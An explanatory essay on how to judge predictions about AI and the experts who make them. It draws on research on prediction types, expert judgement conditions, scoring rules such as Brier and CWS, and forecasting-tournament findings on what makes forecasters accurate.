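# How to assess predictions about AI and the experts who make them

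## What counts as a prediction, and what it can rest on

People have forecast the future of artificial intelligence (AI) for as long as the field has existed. In 1950 Alan Turing, one of the founders of computing, estimated how well machines would pass for human in conversation by 2000. Computer scientists, philosophers and journalists have since predicted, usually with confidence, that human-level AI is impossible, that it is close, or something in between. Governments, companies and individuals have to plan around some of these forecasts years before anyone can check whether they were right, so they need other ways to judge them.

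Two forecasts show how hard it can be to check a prediction. In 2011 J. Storrs Hall, a writer on AI and nanotechnology, predicted that AIs would be replacing scientists and others in thinking professions within a decade. In 2012 the physicist David Deutsch argued that nobody could build a true AI without a fundamentally new understanding of epistemology, the theory of knowledge. Both could be right only if someone developed that understanding and used it to build such AIs within Hall's decade. Readers in 2012 could not check either forecast, but we now know Hall's was wrong, because scientists were still at work when his decade ended in 2021. Deutsch gave no date, so people can argue about his forecast indefinitely.

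*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) counts every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction. A statement is falsifiable, in the philosopher Karl Popper's sense, if some possible observation would show it to be false. The definition covers dated forecasts, conditional statements ("if X happens, Y will follow") and claims that something is impossible, such as the claim, based on the conservation of energy, that every perpetual motion machine will fail. It excludes "human-level AI will arrive eventually", which nobody can refute because there is always more time to wait. Adding "by 2040" would make that statement a prediction, because it could then be shown to be false.

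A prediction can give a date and still be unclear about what would fulfil it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, thought this testable as written. In the Turing test, an interrogator converses by text with a person and a machine and tries to identify the person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, used five-minute conversations, and interrogators picked the language model GPT-4.5, instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, as the human 73% of the time. Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, set no time limit and followed Turing's own guidelines as closely as they could, and only one participant mistook the model for a person. Their keywords list GPT-4, an older model, so the time limit may not explain the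 whole difference. Kurzweil's forecast has already come true if five-minute conversations count, but it had not come true in the test without a time limit, and his wording doesn't specify which version applies.

### Four types of prediction, six grounds

Armstrong and colleagues sort AI predictions into four types.

| Type | What the forecaster asserts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline or outcome | A milestone will arrive by some date | Hall in 2011: AIs will be replacing scientists within a decade |
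| Scenario | If certain conditions hold, an outcome will follow | The economist Robin Hanson in 1994: human-level AI that is easy to copy and cheap to run will cause mass unemployment |
| Plan | If someone carries out this plan, it will work | Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom in 2008: engineers can get to AI by copying a human brain in fine detail and running the copy as software |
| Issue or metastatement | An approach, or the whole field, has a certain problem or property | Deutsch in 2012: AI needs a new epistemology |

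The type of prediction determines when it can be tested. A timeline prediction can be checked on the date it gives. Hanson's scenario can't be tested until somebody builds the cheap, copyable machine, however long that takes. Even a plan that has failed can be defended, since its supporters can always say that the people who tried it did it badly.

Armstrong and colleagues then ask what a prediction rests on, and list six grounds. Most real forecasts mix several.

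A causal model includes what produces the outcome, so changing the causes changes the prediction. Physics uses models of this kind. In AI, a forecaster who derived progress from spending on chips and the number of researchers would have a causal model, and halving the spending would change the forecast date. A non-causal model extends a past pattern without including what produces it. The standard example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. It has worked very well, but it gives a critic no causes to examine, so Armstrong proposed the counterfactual resiliency test, which checks whether such a pattern would have held if history had gone differently.

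The outside view means predicting a case from the record of a group of cases said to be like it. Kurzweil noticed that hard drive sizes, network capacity and pixels per dollar had all grown along curves like Moore's law, put AI in the same group, and concluded that it would grow that way too. Armstrong and colleagues cite evidence that the outside view improves accuracy in some domains. They also observe that forecasters rarely justify their choice of group, and that choice can determine the prediction. For example, in their proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer workshop on AI, the organisers expected ten people to make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language. They had a long record of solving hard problems with simple models, and Armstrong thinks they implicitly put AI among the problems they could solve. A commenter on Armstrong's *AI prediction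 case study 1* (2013) instead grouped the proposal with ambitious scientific and industrial projects such as the failed Fifth Generation computer project, and the record of that group would have led one to expect trouble.

Philosophical arguments are common in this field. Some are meant to show that AI is impossible, but the more useful ones identify a problem that builders will have to solve. Expert judgement fills the gaps that an argument leaves. Suppose an expert says that AI will arrive when computers reach a certain power, and uses Moore's law to estimate the year. Moore's law gives a date for the computing power, but only the expert's judgement links that power to AI. How reliable such judgement is depends mainly on the kind of task the expert faces.

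The last thing a prediction can rest on is the judgement of non-experts, including experts speaking outside their own field. Armstrong and colleagues expect famous physicists, chief executives and historians to do no better on AI than anyone else. Their arguments may still be good, but if a step is missing, a reader should not assume they could supply it. On this view, a reader should believe Deutsch only as far as his philosophical argument justifies, regardless of his expertise in physics.

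### Getting a testable claim out of a text

Much writing about AI contains no sentence that anyone could check. Armstrong and colleagues try to extract a checkable claim from such writing by asking, in effect, what someone who accepted the argument would expect to see that someone who rejected it would not.

Claims about AI often predict less than they seem to. The computer scientist Bruce Edmonds argued from a set of mathematical results that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. This still allows a program that beats every human in every situation a human will ever meet, so people who accept his claim should expect almost the same future as people who doubt it. The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence, a statement within a formal system that amounts to "this statement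 has no proof here". Lucas set no limit on what machines could do, so his claim can't be tested. Armstrong and colleagues draw a weaker claim from his argument, that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AIs. This is more likely to be true, but someone still needs to define what would count as a problem.

This method is easy to abuse. Schopenhauer's satirical manual on winning arguments opens with the advice to broaden an opponent's claim as far as possible and narrow one's own, because broad claims are easier to refute. Armstrong and colleagues warn against both moves. The extractor should find the most reasonable falsifiable version of the argument, whether or not they like the argument, and only then consider whether it is true.

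### Three predictions from the Chinese Room

Their hardest case is one of the best-known arguments in recent philosophy. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) attacked what he called strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things. He imagined himself locked in a room with sheets of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and rules in English for matching some symbols with others. People outside pass in more symbols, and he follows the rules to pass symbols back. Unknown to him, the incoming symbols are questions, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. Searle argued that he would still understand no Chinese, and that neither would a computer running the same program, since it has nothing that he lacks.

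No behaviour could count against this conclusion, because Searle grants the program perfect answers at the start. He had no quarrel with weak AI, the use of computers as tools for studying the mind. Philosophers have not agreed on whether he was right: the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* still reports no consensus. From this unpromising material Armstrong and colleagues extract three predictions:

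1. Philosophical progress on the gap between syntax (manipulating symbols) and semantics (grasping what they mean) may help people design better AIs.
2. The proponents of "good old-fashioned AI", the dominant approach of the time, which worked through logic and explicit symbols, wrongly credit simple programs with understanding, and their approach will not succeed.
3. Other things being equal, an AI project that uses brain-like components is more likely to succeed than one that copies the functional properties of the mind.

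They judge the predictions about philosophical progress and old-fashioned AI correct, citing the field's move away from that approach as proof. They think it is too early to judge the prediction about brain-like components.

The claim about philosophical progress barely meets the paper's own definition of a prediction, because it is hard to name an observation that would refute "may help". The decline of one research programme also doesn't show that philosophy helped anybody build the next one. The paper motivates the claim with Searle's attack on the computer scientist John McCarthy, who had written that even thermostats can have beliefs. In that attack, Searle wrote that he was asserting his view without argument.

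The prediction about old-fashioned AI has more substance. Programs of the period used suggestive labels. SHRDLU, which its author Terry Winograd described in 1971, could respond sensibly to a request to pick up a big red block, and people easily read more into the words "red" and "block" than the program contained. Searle said that such programs understand nothing, which is a sound criticism of how researchers talked. But his argument doesn't support the prediction that old-fashioned AI "will not succeed." He aimed it at any program, including one that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain, so it gives no reason to expect symbolic AI to do worse than its successors. It also gives no reason to expect any program to fail in performance.

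Readers of the web forum LessWrong made this objection when the case study appeared there. One of them added that symbolic AI had failed because of complexity, since nobody could write down all of common knowledge and the number of inferences exploded. Searle never mentioned complexity, and the commenter suspected hindsight. Armstrong (2013), in the comments on *AI prediction case study 3*, conceded that he was stretching the argument beyond its scope. He said that a lot of thought had gone into the intuitions behind it and that he wanted to get something out of them, but he did not claim that the predictions were good. The 2014 paper denies that the decline of symbolic AI vindicates Searle's approach, but marks the prediction correct a page later.

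The authors imagine two equal teams racing to pass the Turing test, one writing ordinary software and the other building with brain tissue or similar components. The second team should win if only its machine can understand, and if real understanding makes it easier to appear to understand. Armstrong and Sotala had earlier framed the race around which machine would *seem conscious*. Both versions assume that having the quality makes it easier to display, and Searle gives that assumption no support. He wrote that simulation needs only the right input, the right output and a program in between. Critics read him as holding that understanding makes no difference to behaviour. They object, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, that evolution could then never have selected for it.

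Today's language models run on artificial neural networks, but that does not make this prediction a hit. Searle held that a simulation of neurons, even one carried out with water pipes and valves, copies only their formal pattern and leaves out the causal powers that matter. By his argument, a neural network on a computer is still a program, like the one in his room, so the result that Jones and Bergen report counts for the software team. Strictly, the question is still open because no equal race has taken place, but if the models lack real understanding, that did not keep them from passing a five-minute test.

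The extraction is a fair attempt to learn from Searle's intuitions, and Armstrong openly says it is only that, but it isn't a fair account of what Searle predicted. The distortion mostly favours Searle, because it credits him with two successes he never claimed. Anyone keeping a record of forecasters should leave his name off all three predictions.

### Scoring a probability

Extraction produces a claim that will turn out true or false. Careful forecasters often attach a probability to it. A single outcome can't prove such a forecast wrong, because an event with a 70% chance may or may not happen. But over many forecasts, we can check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they call 70% likely will happen.

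The Brier score for a forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is coded as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who says 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. The final score is the average over all questions, and lower is better.

Suppose she answers ten questions with 70% each time and seven of the events occur. Her average score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. If she had said 90% every time, she would have scored 0.25, the same as if she had answered 50% to everything. Overconfidence can therefore cancel all the benefit of leaning the right way. Skill also involves telling which events will happen. Her 70% answers were perfectly calibrated, but she had no idea which three events would fail. A rival who gave 90% to the seven that happened and 10% to the three that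 did not would score 0.01, despite being a little underconfident.

All of this requires questions whose answers are known and forecasts with stated probabilities. Hall's forecast, as Armstrong and colleagues report it, came without a probability. The arrival of human-level AI is a single event, and forecasts of it will be scored too late to help anyone who had to make decisions beforehand.

Until then, a reader can judge a forecast in four ways. The first is to ask whether people who make this kind of judgement ever get the chance to learn from their mistakes. The second is to check the forecaster's record on questions that events have already settled. If there is no record, the reader can look for outward signs of expertise, such as training, standing among colleagues and a willingness to make claims that could be proved wrong. Finally, the reader can examine the model behind the claim,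 whoever made it, to see what it assumes and what would make it fail.

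## Judging by the task: where expert judgement can be learned

By the early 1990s, psychologists had some research describing experts' impressive skill and some describing experts who did badly despite long experience. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that the two groups of researchers had studied different kinds of work. Those who studied decisions had looked mainly at experts on human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had concentrated on subjects whose material stays constant, such as physics.

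*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a review in which Shanteau found real expertise among astronomers, chess masters, soil judges, accountants and grain inspectors, among others. He found poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists, which is the best evidence that the task matters more than the person. An auditor may judge accounts receivable (the money customers owe a firm) well and signs of fraud much less well. Her training and talent are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the task.

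Research on weather forecasting supports the same conclusion. In *The importance of the task in analyzing expert judgment*, Stewart, Roebber and Bosart (1997) analysed forecasts of temperature and precipitation. Accuracy differed far more between the two tasks than between forecasters, and they could predict the difference between the tasks from their features. For judging how far to trust one of these forecasts, knowing whether it was for temperature or precipitation would have been more useful than knowing who made it.

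Shanteau looked for features that separated the tasks experts do well from those they do badly. Armstrong and colleagues reprint his table without examples, so the examples below are only illustrations, using professions from his two lists. A "stimulus" is whatever the expert has to judge.

| Feature (good side / poor side) | Example on the good side | Example on the poor side |
|---|---|---|
| Static / changing stimuli | A soil sample stays the same while the judge examines it | A clinical psychologist's patient changes between sessions |
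| Decisions about things / behaviour | An astronomer works out where a planet will be | A personnel selector guesses how an applicant will behave at work |
| Experts agree / disagree on the stimuli | Two chess masters see the same position | Two psychiatrists may describe one patient's symptoms differently |
| More / less predictable problems | An insurance analyst estimates how many of 10,000 drivers will crash | A stockbroker tries to foresee a price that already reflects public information |
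| Some / few errors expected | Buyers know that a livestock judge will misjudge some animals | The public expects a court judge never to free someone who then kills |
| Repetitive / unique tasks | A grain inspector grades one load after another | An intelligence analyst must say whether one particular government will fall |
| Feedback available / unavailable | A chess master soon finds out whether a plan worked | An admissions officer never learns how rejected applicants would have done |
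| Objective / only subjective analysis | A mathematician can check a proof line by line | A psychiatrist has no blood test for most disorders |
| Problem can / can't be broken into parts | An accountant can check the books entry by entry | A court judge must reach one sentence from considerations with no common scale |
| Decision aids common / rare | A test pilot has instruments and checklists | An admissions officer reading a personal essay has little but her own impression |

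A plausible reason for the row on errors is that people who are supposed to be infallible have reason to explain away their mistakes rather than admit and study them.

Shanteau found the table's ten features by comparing about twenty professions whose performance he already knew, so some of the features may fit by luck. The table also doesn't show how much each feature counts, and several overlap. Chess is very hard and people still master it, so the table does more than separate easy tasks from hard ones. *The moderating effects of problem characteristics on experts' and novices' judgments* argues that experts' lead over novices should be largest on moderately structured problems, presumably because novices can also solve the most structured ones and even experts can't solve the least structured.

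### Two conditions for trusting intuition

Kahneman and Klein came from the two opposed research traditions. Klein had studied firefighting commanders, expecting them to choose between two plans. They usually considered only one, which came to mind from experience. They imagined carrying it out and changed it if they saw a flaw. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell how each would do. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He called this the illusion of validity.

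They worked together for several years, expecting to disagree on many issues, and found that they agreed on most. Their sharpest remaining differences were emotional: Kahneman enjoyed seeing overconfident pseudo-experts get their comeuppance, and Klein enjoyed hearing about bureaucratic procedures that failed. They could agree because both accepted the psychologist Herbert Simon's view that intuition is recognition. Something in the situation acts as a cue, and the cue brings back what the expert has learned. Two conditions follow:

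1. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues about what will happen.
2. The expert must have had a chance to learn those cues, through long practice with prompt and clear feedback.

Nurses in intensive care units for newborns met both conditions, because the infants' bodies gave reliable signs of infection and the nurses had seen enough sick infants to learn them. Researchers found that the nurses could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. The researchers identified the cues by interviewing the nurses in detail about past cases. Some cues were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the cues.

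Stock picking fails the first condition, because if public information could reliably predict a share price, traders would already have moved the price. An experienced firefighter can fail the second when a burning skyscraper has damage that nobody on the crew has seen before. Feedback can't make up for a lack of regularity. Larrick and Feiler write in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience gives accurate feedback only if the task is itself predictable. Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted.

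A regular environment can still involve a lot of chance. Poker players can't know the next card, but good bets pay off often enough for players to learn which ones they are. At the other extreme, Kahneman and Klein call long-range political forecasting impossible. They cite a long study by the political scientist Philip Tetlock, in which experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers, and ask how anyone could have foreseen the twentieth century when the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao could have been female. One study doesn't prove that nobody could do better, but it is a good reason to distrust a forecaster who offers only experience.

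An expert's confidence doesn't tell a reader whether the two conditions hold. People can't feel the difference between a skilled intuition and a guess, because both just come to mind. They tend to be more confident when the pieces of evidence fit together, whatever the quality of that evidence, so several weak reports that repeat one another can make someone very sure. In one well-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The price that comes to mind for the ball is 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. About half the students at universities such as MIT and Harvard got it wrong, even though a few seconds of checking would have exposed the mistake.

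Real skill can make overconfidence worse when it covers only part of a job. Kahneman and Klein call such partial skill fractionated expertise, and think it is the norm. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a firm will succeed commercially, but have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced. She gets plenty of feedback on her short-term judgements and very little on her long-term ones, and success with the short-term ones makes her more confident in the others. *Expertise of Court Judges* (2010) likewise argues for assessing experts on the specific tasks they perform rather than on general traits. So an AI researcher who can tell which experiments will work has not thereby shown that they can predict what AI will do in twenty years.

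### Scoring a judge without knowing the answers

In many fields nobody can say what the right answer was, so nobody can measure accuracy. Weiss and Shanteau (2003), in *Empirical assessment of expertise*, proposed a measure that doesn't need the right answers. They reasoned that an expert should respond differently to different cases (discrimination) and similarly to the same case when it comes up again (consistency). Each is easy to achieve alone. A judge who gives every case the same mark is perfectly consistent, and one who picks numbers at random will mark different cases differently. Their index, known as CWS after Cochran, Weiss and Shanteau, therefore divides discrimination by inconsistency:

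CWS = (mean square between cases) / (mean square between repeated judgements of the same case)

Suppose three pigs weigh 100, 110 and 120 kg, and two judges estimate each weight twice without knowing that they are seeing the same animals again.

| Pig's true weight | Anna's estimates | Ben's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 100 kg | 98, 102 | 119, 121 |
| 110 kg | 108, 112 | 109, 111 |
| 120 kg | 118, 122 | 99, 101 |

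Anna's average estimates for the three pigs are 100, 110 and 120, and her overall average is 110. To calculate discrimination, we square the difference between each pig's average and the overall average, add the squares, multiply by the two estimates per pig, and divide by one less than the number of pigs. This gives 2 × (10² + 0² + 10²) / 2 = 200. To calculate inconsistency, we square the difference between each estimate and her average for that pig, add the six squares, and divide by three, because each pig has one repeat estimate. This gives 6 × 2² / 3 = 8. Her CWS is 200 / 8 = 25.

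Ben ranks the pigs in reverse order, but his averages are just as spread out, so his discrimination is also 200. His estimates differ from his own averages by only 1 kg, so his inconsistency is 6 × 1² / 3 = 2 and his CWS is 100. He scores four times as high as Anna, although his estimates are wrong by almost 14 kg on average and hers by 2 kg. If he added 50 kg to every estimate, his score would stay the same.

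Weiss and Shanteau knew this, and called a high score necessary but not sufficient for expertise. In *Criteria for performance evaluation*, Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009) tested how closely the CWS index follows accuracy on tasks with known answers. They ranked 20 students on mental arithmetic and 12 golfers on putting, once by accuracy and once by CWS. The two rankings correlated moderately, at 0.46 for arithmetic and 0.68 for putting (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation), but the groups were small. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins had qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students rate the risk in weather scenarios. In their first study, the three groups' scores did not differ significantly, and flight experience was unrelated to the score.

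The index could still screen out some AI forecasters. An assessor could ask a forecaster how likely each of twenty milestones is by 2035, then repeat the questions a month later. If the answers to the same question varied about as much as the answers to different questions, the CWS would be close to 1, and the forecaster would have shown no ability to tell likely milestones from unlikely ones. A high score would show only that the forecaster has stable opinions.

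### The date of human-level AI and next year's scores

Armstrong and Sotala applied Shanteau's table to predictions of when human-level AI will arrive. They found only one feature clearly in the forecasters' favour, that people expect errors. The lack of feedback worried them most. They wrote in 2012 that most AI experts would get no feedback on their predictions and would have to rely on untested impressions.

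Predicting next year's best score on a benchmark is a different task. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems that developers use to compare AI systems. The table below shows which side of Shanteau's table each task falls on.

| Feature | Date of human-level AI | Next year's best score on a named benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Static stimuli | Poor: methods, funding and ideas of "human-level" all shift | Mixed: the problems stay fixed but the systems change |
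| Things or behaviour | Mixed: the date depends on machines and on what companies and governments do | Mixed: companies decide what to build and release |
| Experts agree on the stimuli | Poor: they dispute what would count and which evidence matters | Good, if the question fixes the test conditions |
| Predictability | Poor, or at best unknown | Better: this year's score is a starting point, though jumps happen |
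| Errors expected | Good | Good |
| Repetition | Poor: it happens once | Good: there are many benchmarks, every year |
| Feedback | Poor: none until the date passes or the machine arrives | Good: an answer within a year |
| Objective analysis | Mostly poor: data exist, but only judgement links them to human-level AI | Good: past scores are on record |
| Can be broken into parts | Mixed: nobody can show that the list of parts is complete | Good: current score, recent gains, room left before the maximum |
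| Decision aids | Mixed: formal models exist, but no outcome has tested them | Good: trend lines, and the forecaster's own past errors |

Many AI forecasts now resolve within months, so short-range forecasters get the feedback and repetition that help experts develop good judgement. Objective analysis and decision aids have improved too, because every round of results adds data. Conditions for predicting the date of human-level AI have improved much less. The improvement is mostly in breaking the problem into parts, since forecasters can now predict intermediate steps and find out fairly soon whether they were right. Armstrong and Sotala recommended such decomposition in 2012, and noted that a surprisingly large number of forecasters didn't do it.

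Practice on short-range questions can lead to the kind of overconfidence that Kahneman and Klein saw in finance. Someone who has predicted benchmark scores well for three years has good reason to be confident about the fourth, but may feel just as confident about 2045 without having had any feedback on such long-range predictions. The feedback can also mislead. If test problems leak into training data, scores will rise without a matching rise in ability. A forecaster who correctly predicted the higher score may then wrongly conclude that she understands how fast AI is improving.

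### Grind and insight

The width of a forecaster's error bars should also depend on what kind of work remains. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish grind, where hard work and money will solve the problem, from insight, where the solution needs new and unexpected ideas. The difference is one of degree, and most large projects need some of both.

People predict grind fairly well. Project managers are often good at estimating how long a project will take, if they aren't directly involved in it. Announced release dates for video games are often too optimistic but seldom absurd, even though the games take a lot of creative work. Armstrong and Sotala offer Moore's law as the extreme case, because the efforts of many engineers average out to a fairly steady curve.

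Forecasters have much less evidence for predicting when an insight will come. Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis about prime numbers in 1859, and mathematicians still had no proof when Armstrong and Sotala wrote, and seldom tried to predict when one would come. The problem's age suggests that a solution probably isn't imminent, but gives little other guidance on timing. AI is even harder to predict, because mathematicians know exactly what they have to prove, while nobody can list the ideas that AI still needs.

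Suppose a project has 25 consecutive stages, each taking a year on average with a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of six months. If delays in different stages are unrelated, early finishes partly offset late ones. The whole project then takes 25 years on average with a standard deviation of only 2.5 years, and an 80% range runs from about 22 to 28 years. Real delays often share a cause, such as a budget cut, so a realistic range would be wider.

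Now suppose that the project needs one idea, and that there is a 4% chance each year that somebody has it. The average wait is again 25 years, but the 80% range runs from about 3 years to 56. After 20 years without the idea, the expected wait is still another 25 years. If any one of five separate ideas would do, each with its own 4% chance, the yearly chance rises to about 18% and the average wait falls to between five and six years. Armstrong and Sotala mention this possibility, but say that a forecaster would need good grounds for assuming it.

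A forecaster can't justify narrow error bars just by modelling AI as grind, meaning work that needs no new ideas. Predictions that tie AI's arrival to a level of computing power implicitly model it this way, so they need an argument that this is right. Armstrong and Sotala found that this argument was often missing. They thought that predictions about whole brain emulation, Sandberg and Bostrom's plan, were among the few that made it convincingly.

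A forecaster who can't tell which kind of problem AI is should allow for both. In the invented example, someone who thought AI was equally likely to depend on 25 stages or on a single idea would need an 80% range of roughly 5 to 39 years, even though the average is the same in both cases.

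## Judging by the record: scores, and the traits of accurate forecasters

Political forecasting has most of the features that Shanteau linked to poor expert performance, so it is a hard field in which to find people whose judgement is reliably better than others'. Tetlock began looking for such people in the 1980s. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers almost twenty years of forecasts by 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism.

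According to Collins in *Expert Political judgment*, each question offered three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and the expert divided ten points among them. An expert who gave 2, 5 and 3 points had in effect stated probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%. Each answer therefore contained three probabilities, which may explain why the Long Now Foundation (2007) counts 28,000 forecasts in the project while WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* counts more than 82,000, about three times as many.

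Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* reports that the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a simple rule that always predicted more of the same. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, experts did badly but others did worse. Kahneman and Klein, however, wrote that newspaper readers did as well as the experts, so whether experts beat non-experts seems to depend on which non-experts are compared. The simple rule is a more useful comparison for judging a forecaster's record, because an expert who was right 80% of the time has shown no skill if predicting "no change" was right 85% of the time.

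The averages hid a difference between two styles of thinking, which Tetlock named after the hedgehog and the fox in an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. A hedgehog explains as much as possible with one big idea, and a fox draws on many smaller ones. Conservatives did no better than liberals, and optimists no better than pessimists, but foxes were better calibrated than hedgehogs. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) puts the correlation between fox-like thinking and calibration at 0.30 to 0.35. It also reports that the experts most in demand with governments and the media tended to be more overconfident (a correlation of 0.33).

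Experts who were better calibrated on one kind of question tended to be better calibrated on others. Calibration on short-range questions correlated at 0.53 with calibration on long-range ones, and calibration inside an expert's specialty correlated at 0.39 with calibration outside it. These figures suggest that some people really are better forecasters, but Tetlock had not designed the project to identify them early and follow them.

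### Forecasters who stayed good

A better test began in 2011, when the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence services, launched a forecasting tournament among five university groups. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won by a wide margin each year, according to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, which the two wrote with colleagues.

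*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed two years of forecasts by 743 of the project's volunteers. IARPA wrote the 199 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device before a certain date. A question stayed open for 109 days on average, and volunteers could revise their forecasts until it closed. They then received a new Brier score. The tournament therefore gave them many questions and a score for each, which political experts usually lack.

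Their version of the Brier score adds up the squared errors for every possible answer, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives double the usual figure on a yes-or-no question. The average volunteer scored 0.30. Someone who gave every answer the same probability would have scored 0.53.

To find out whether skill lasted, the researchers waited until 25 questions had closed and identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters. By then the volunteers had attempted only about 15 questions each. The two groups' scores stayed more than half a standard deviation apart over the remaining 174 questions. If the early differences had been luck, the groups would have scored about the same on those questions.

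Atanasov and Himmelstein provide the strongest single piece of evidence for judging forecasters by their record. They took 515 of the project's forecasters who worked alone, split each person's questions at random into two halves, and compared the scores. The correlation was 0.74, higher than for any measure that did not use outcomes. But both halves included questions from the same months, when a person's effort and circumstances were much the same. From one season to the next, the correlation was only about 0.45. Past scores are therefore still useful for choosing forecasters, but we should expect someone who finished two standard deviations above average to finish only about 0.9 above average the following season.

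Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, asked how long a record must be before it predicts accuracy better than a forecaster's traits do. They used a later IARPA tournament, in which volunteers took tests of reasoning, thinking style and political knowledge before forecasting. Together with age, gender and education, the test results accounted for 14% of the differences in accuracy between forecasters. The researchers then added each person's record after 10 questions had closed, then after 20, and so on up to 80, each time predicting accuracy on the questions still open.

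The record mattered more than the tests once 20 questions had closed. After 80, the full model accounted for 57% of the differences when the researchers measured past accuracy with item response theory, a method from educational testing that gives more weight to questions that separate strong candidates from weak ones. The figure was 34% with a simpler average. But the record included how many forecasts a person had made as well as how accurate they were, and the number of forecasts was the better predictor until about 40 questions had closed. A short record may therefore mostly reflect how much effort a forecaster is making.

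In all these studies, forecasts could be scored only once the outcomes were known. Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2023), in *The Wisdom of Many in Few*, call past accuracy the best predictor of future accuracy, but point out that measuring it takes a lot of time, so it helps to know what else accurate forecasters have in common.

### What accurate forecasters do

The table ranks predictors by their correlation with accuracy. A positive number means people with more of the quality were more accurate. Mellers and colleagues included people who worked in teams. Atanasov and Himmelstein looked only at people who worked alone and, where possible, measured the predictor on one set of questions and accuracy on another.

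| Predictor | Kind | Mellers and colleagues | Atanasov and Himmelstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on other questions | Record | | 0.74 |
| First forecasts close to the crowd's | Behaviour | | 0.52 |
| Frequent updates | Behaviour | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Small updates | Behaviour | | 0.45 |
| Working in a team | Situation | 0.30 | |
| Time spent before forecasting | Behaviour | 0.30 | |
| Reasoning tests | Trait | 0.22 | 0.27 |
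| Political knowledge tests | Knowledge | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Training in probability | Situation | 0.17 | |
| Open-mindedness questionnaire | Trait | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Describing oneself as a fox | Trait | 0.09 (not significant) | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Advanced degree | Background | | About 0 |
| Rating oneself an expert | Background | | 0.00 |

Behaviour predicted accuracy much better than traits did. Mellers and colleagues found that intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness combined had a correlation of 0.31 with accuracy. The correlation was 0.54 for time spent and frequency of updating combined, and 0.64 for all the variables. They calculated these correlations on the same people they had used to fit the model, so the correlations would be lower for a new group.

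A good updater might move from 40% to 43% when a poll comes out, then down to 41% a week later. It didn't take many updates to count as frequent, since the average volunteer made only 1.6 forecasts per question. Updating also helps because later forecasts can use later news. When the researchers counted only each person's first forecast on a question, frequent updaters had no advantage. So frequent updating is a good reason to trust a forecaster's current number, but it is little evidence of how good the first one was. This result gives no reason to trust a date for human-level AI that someone published years ago and has not revisited.

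Scores on reasoning tests, which include puzzles like the bat and ball, predicted accuracy better than the other traits did. The volunteers scored about as high as MIT students on one such test. A test usually predicts less in a group where nearly everyone scores high, so this one might separate forecasters better in a more ordinary group. Reasoning scores also seemed to become less predictive over time. Scores on a test of visual patterns correlated with accuracy at 0.22 over the first 50 questions and at 0.10 over the last 50, perhaps because practice made up for some of the difference in ability.

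Most of the table shows only correlations. For example, better forecasters may enjoy the work more and so spend more time on it. Training and teamwork are exceptions because researchers assigned people to them at random. The training taught volunteers to start from comparable past cases, average several estimates and watch for wishful thinking. It took less than an hour, but Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found that it improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% over four years. Teams had about 15 members, who shared articles and criticised each other's reasons online. Part of the teams' advantage came from spending longer on questions and updating their forecasts more often.

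From the second year on, the project also moved the top 2% of its forecasters into elite teams and called them superforecasters. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024), which compares prediction markets with opinion polls that ask for probabilities, also recommends using a small, select crowd and reports that the gains from doing so hold under both methods.

Open-mindedness is more weakly linked to forecasting accuracy than its reputation suggests. It is measured with a questionnaire about how willing people are to look for evidence against their own views. Himmelstein and colleagues found a correlation of 0.15 between the answers and accuracy in one season of their tournament, and Atanasov and Himmelstein report no correlation in the next season.

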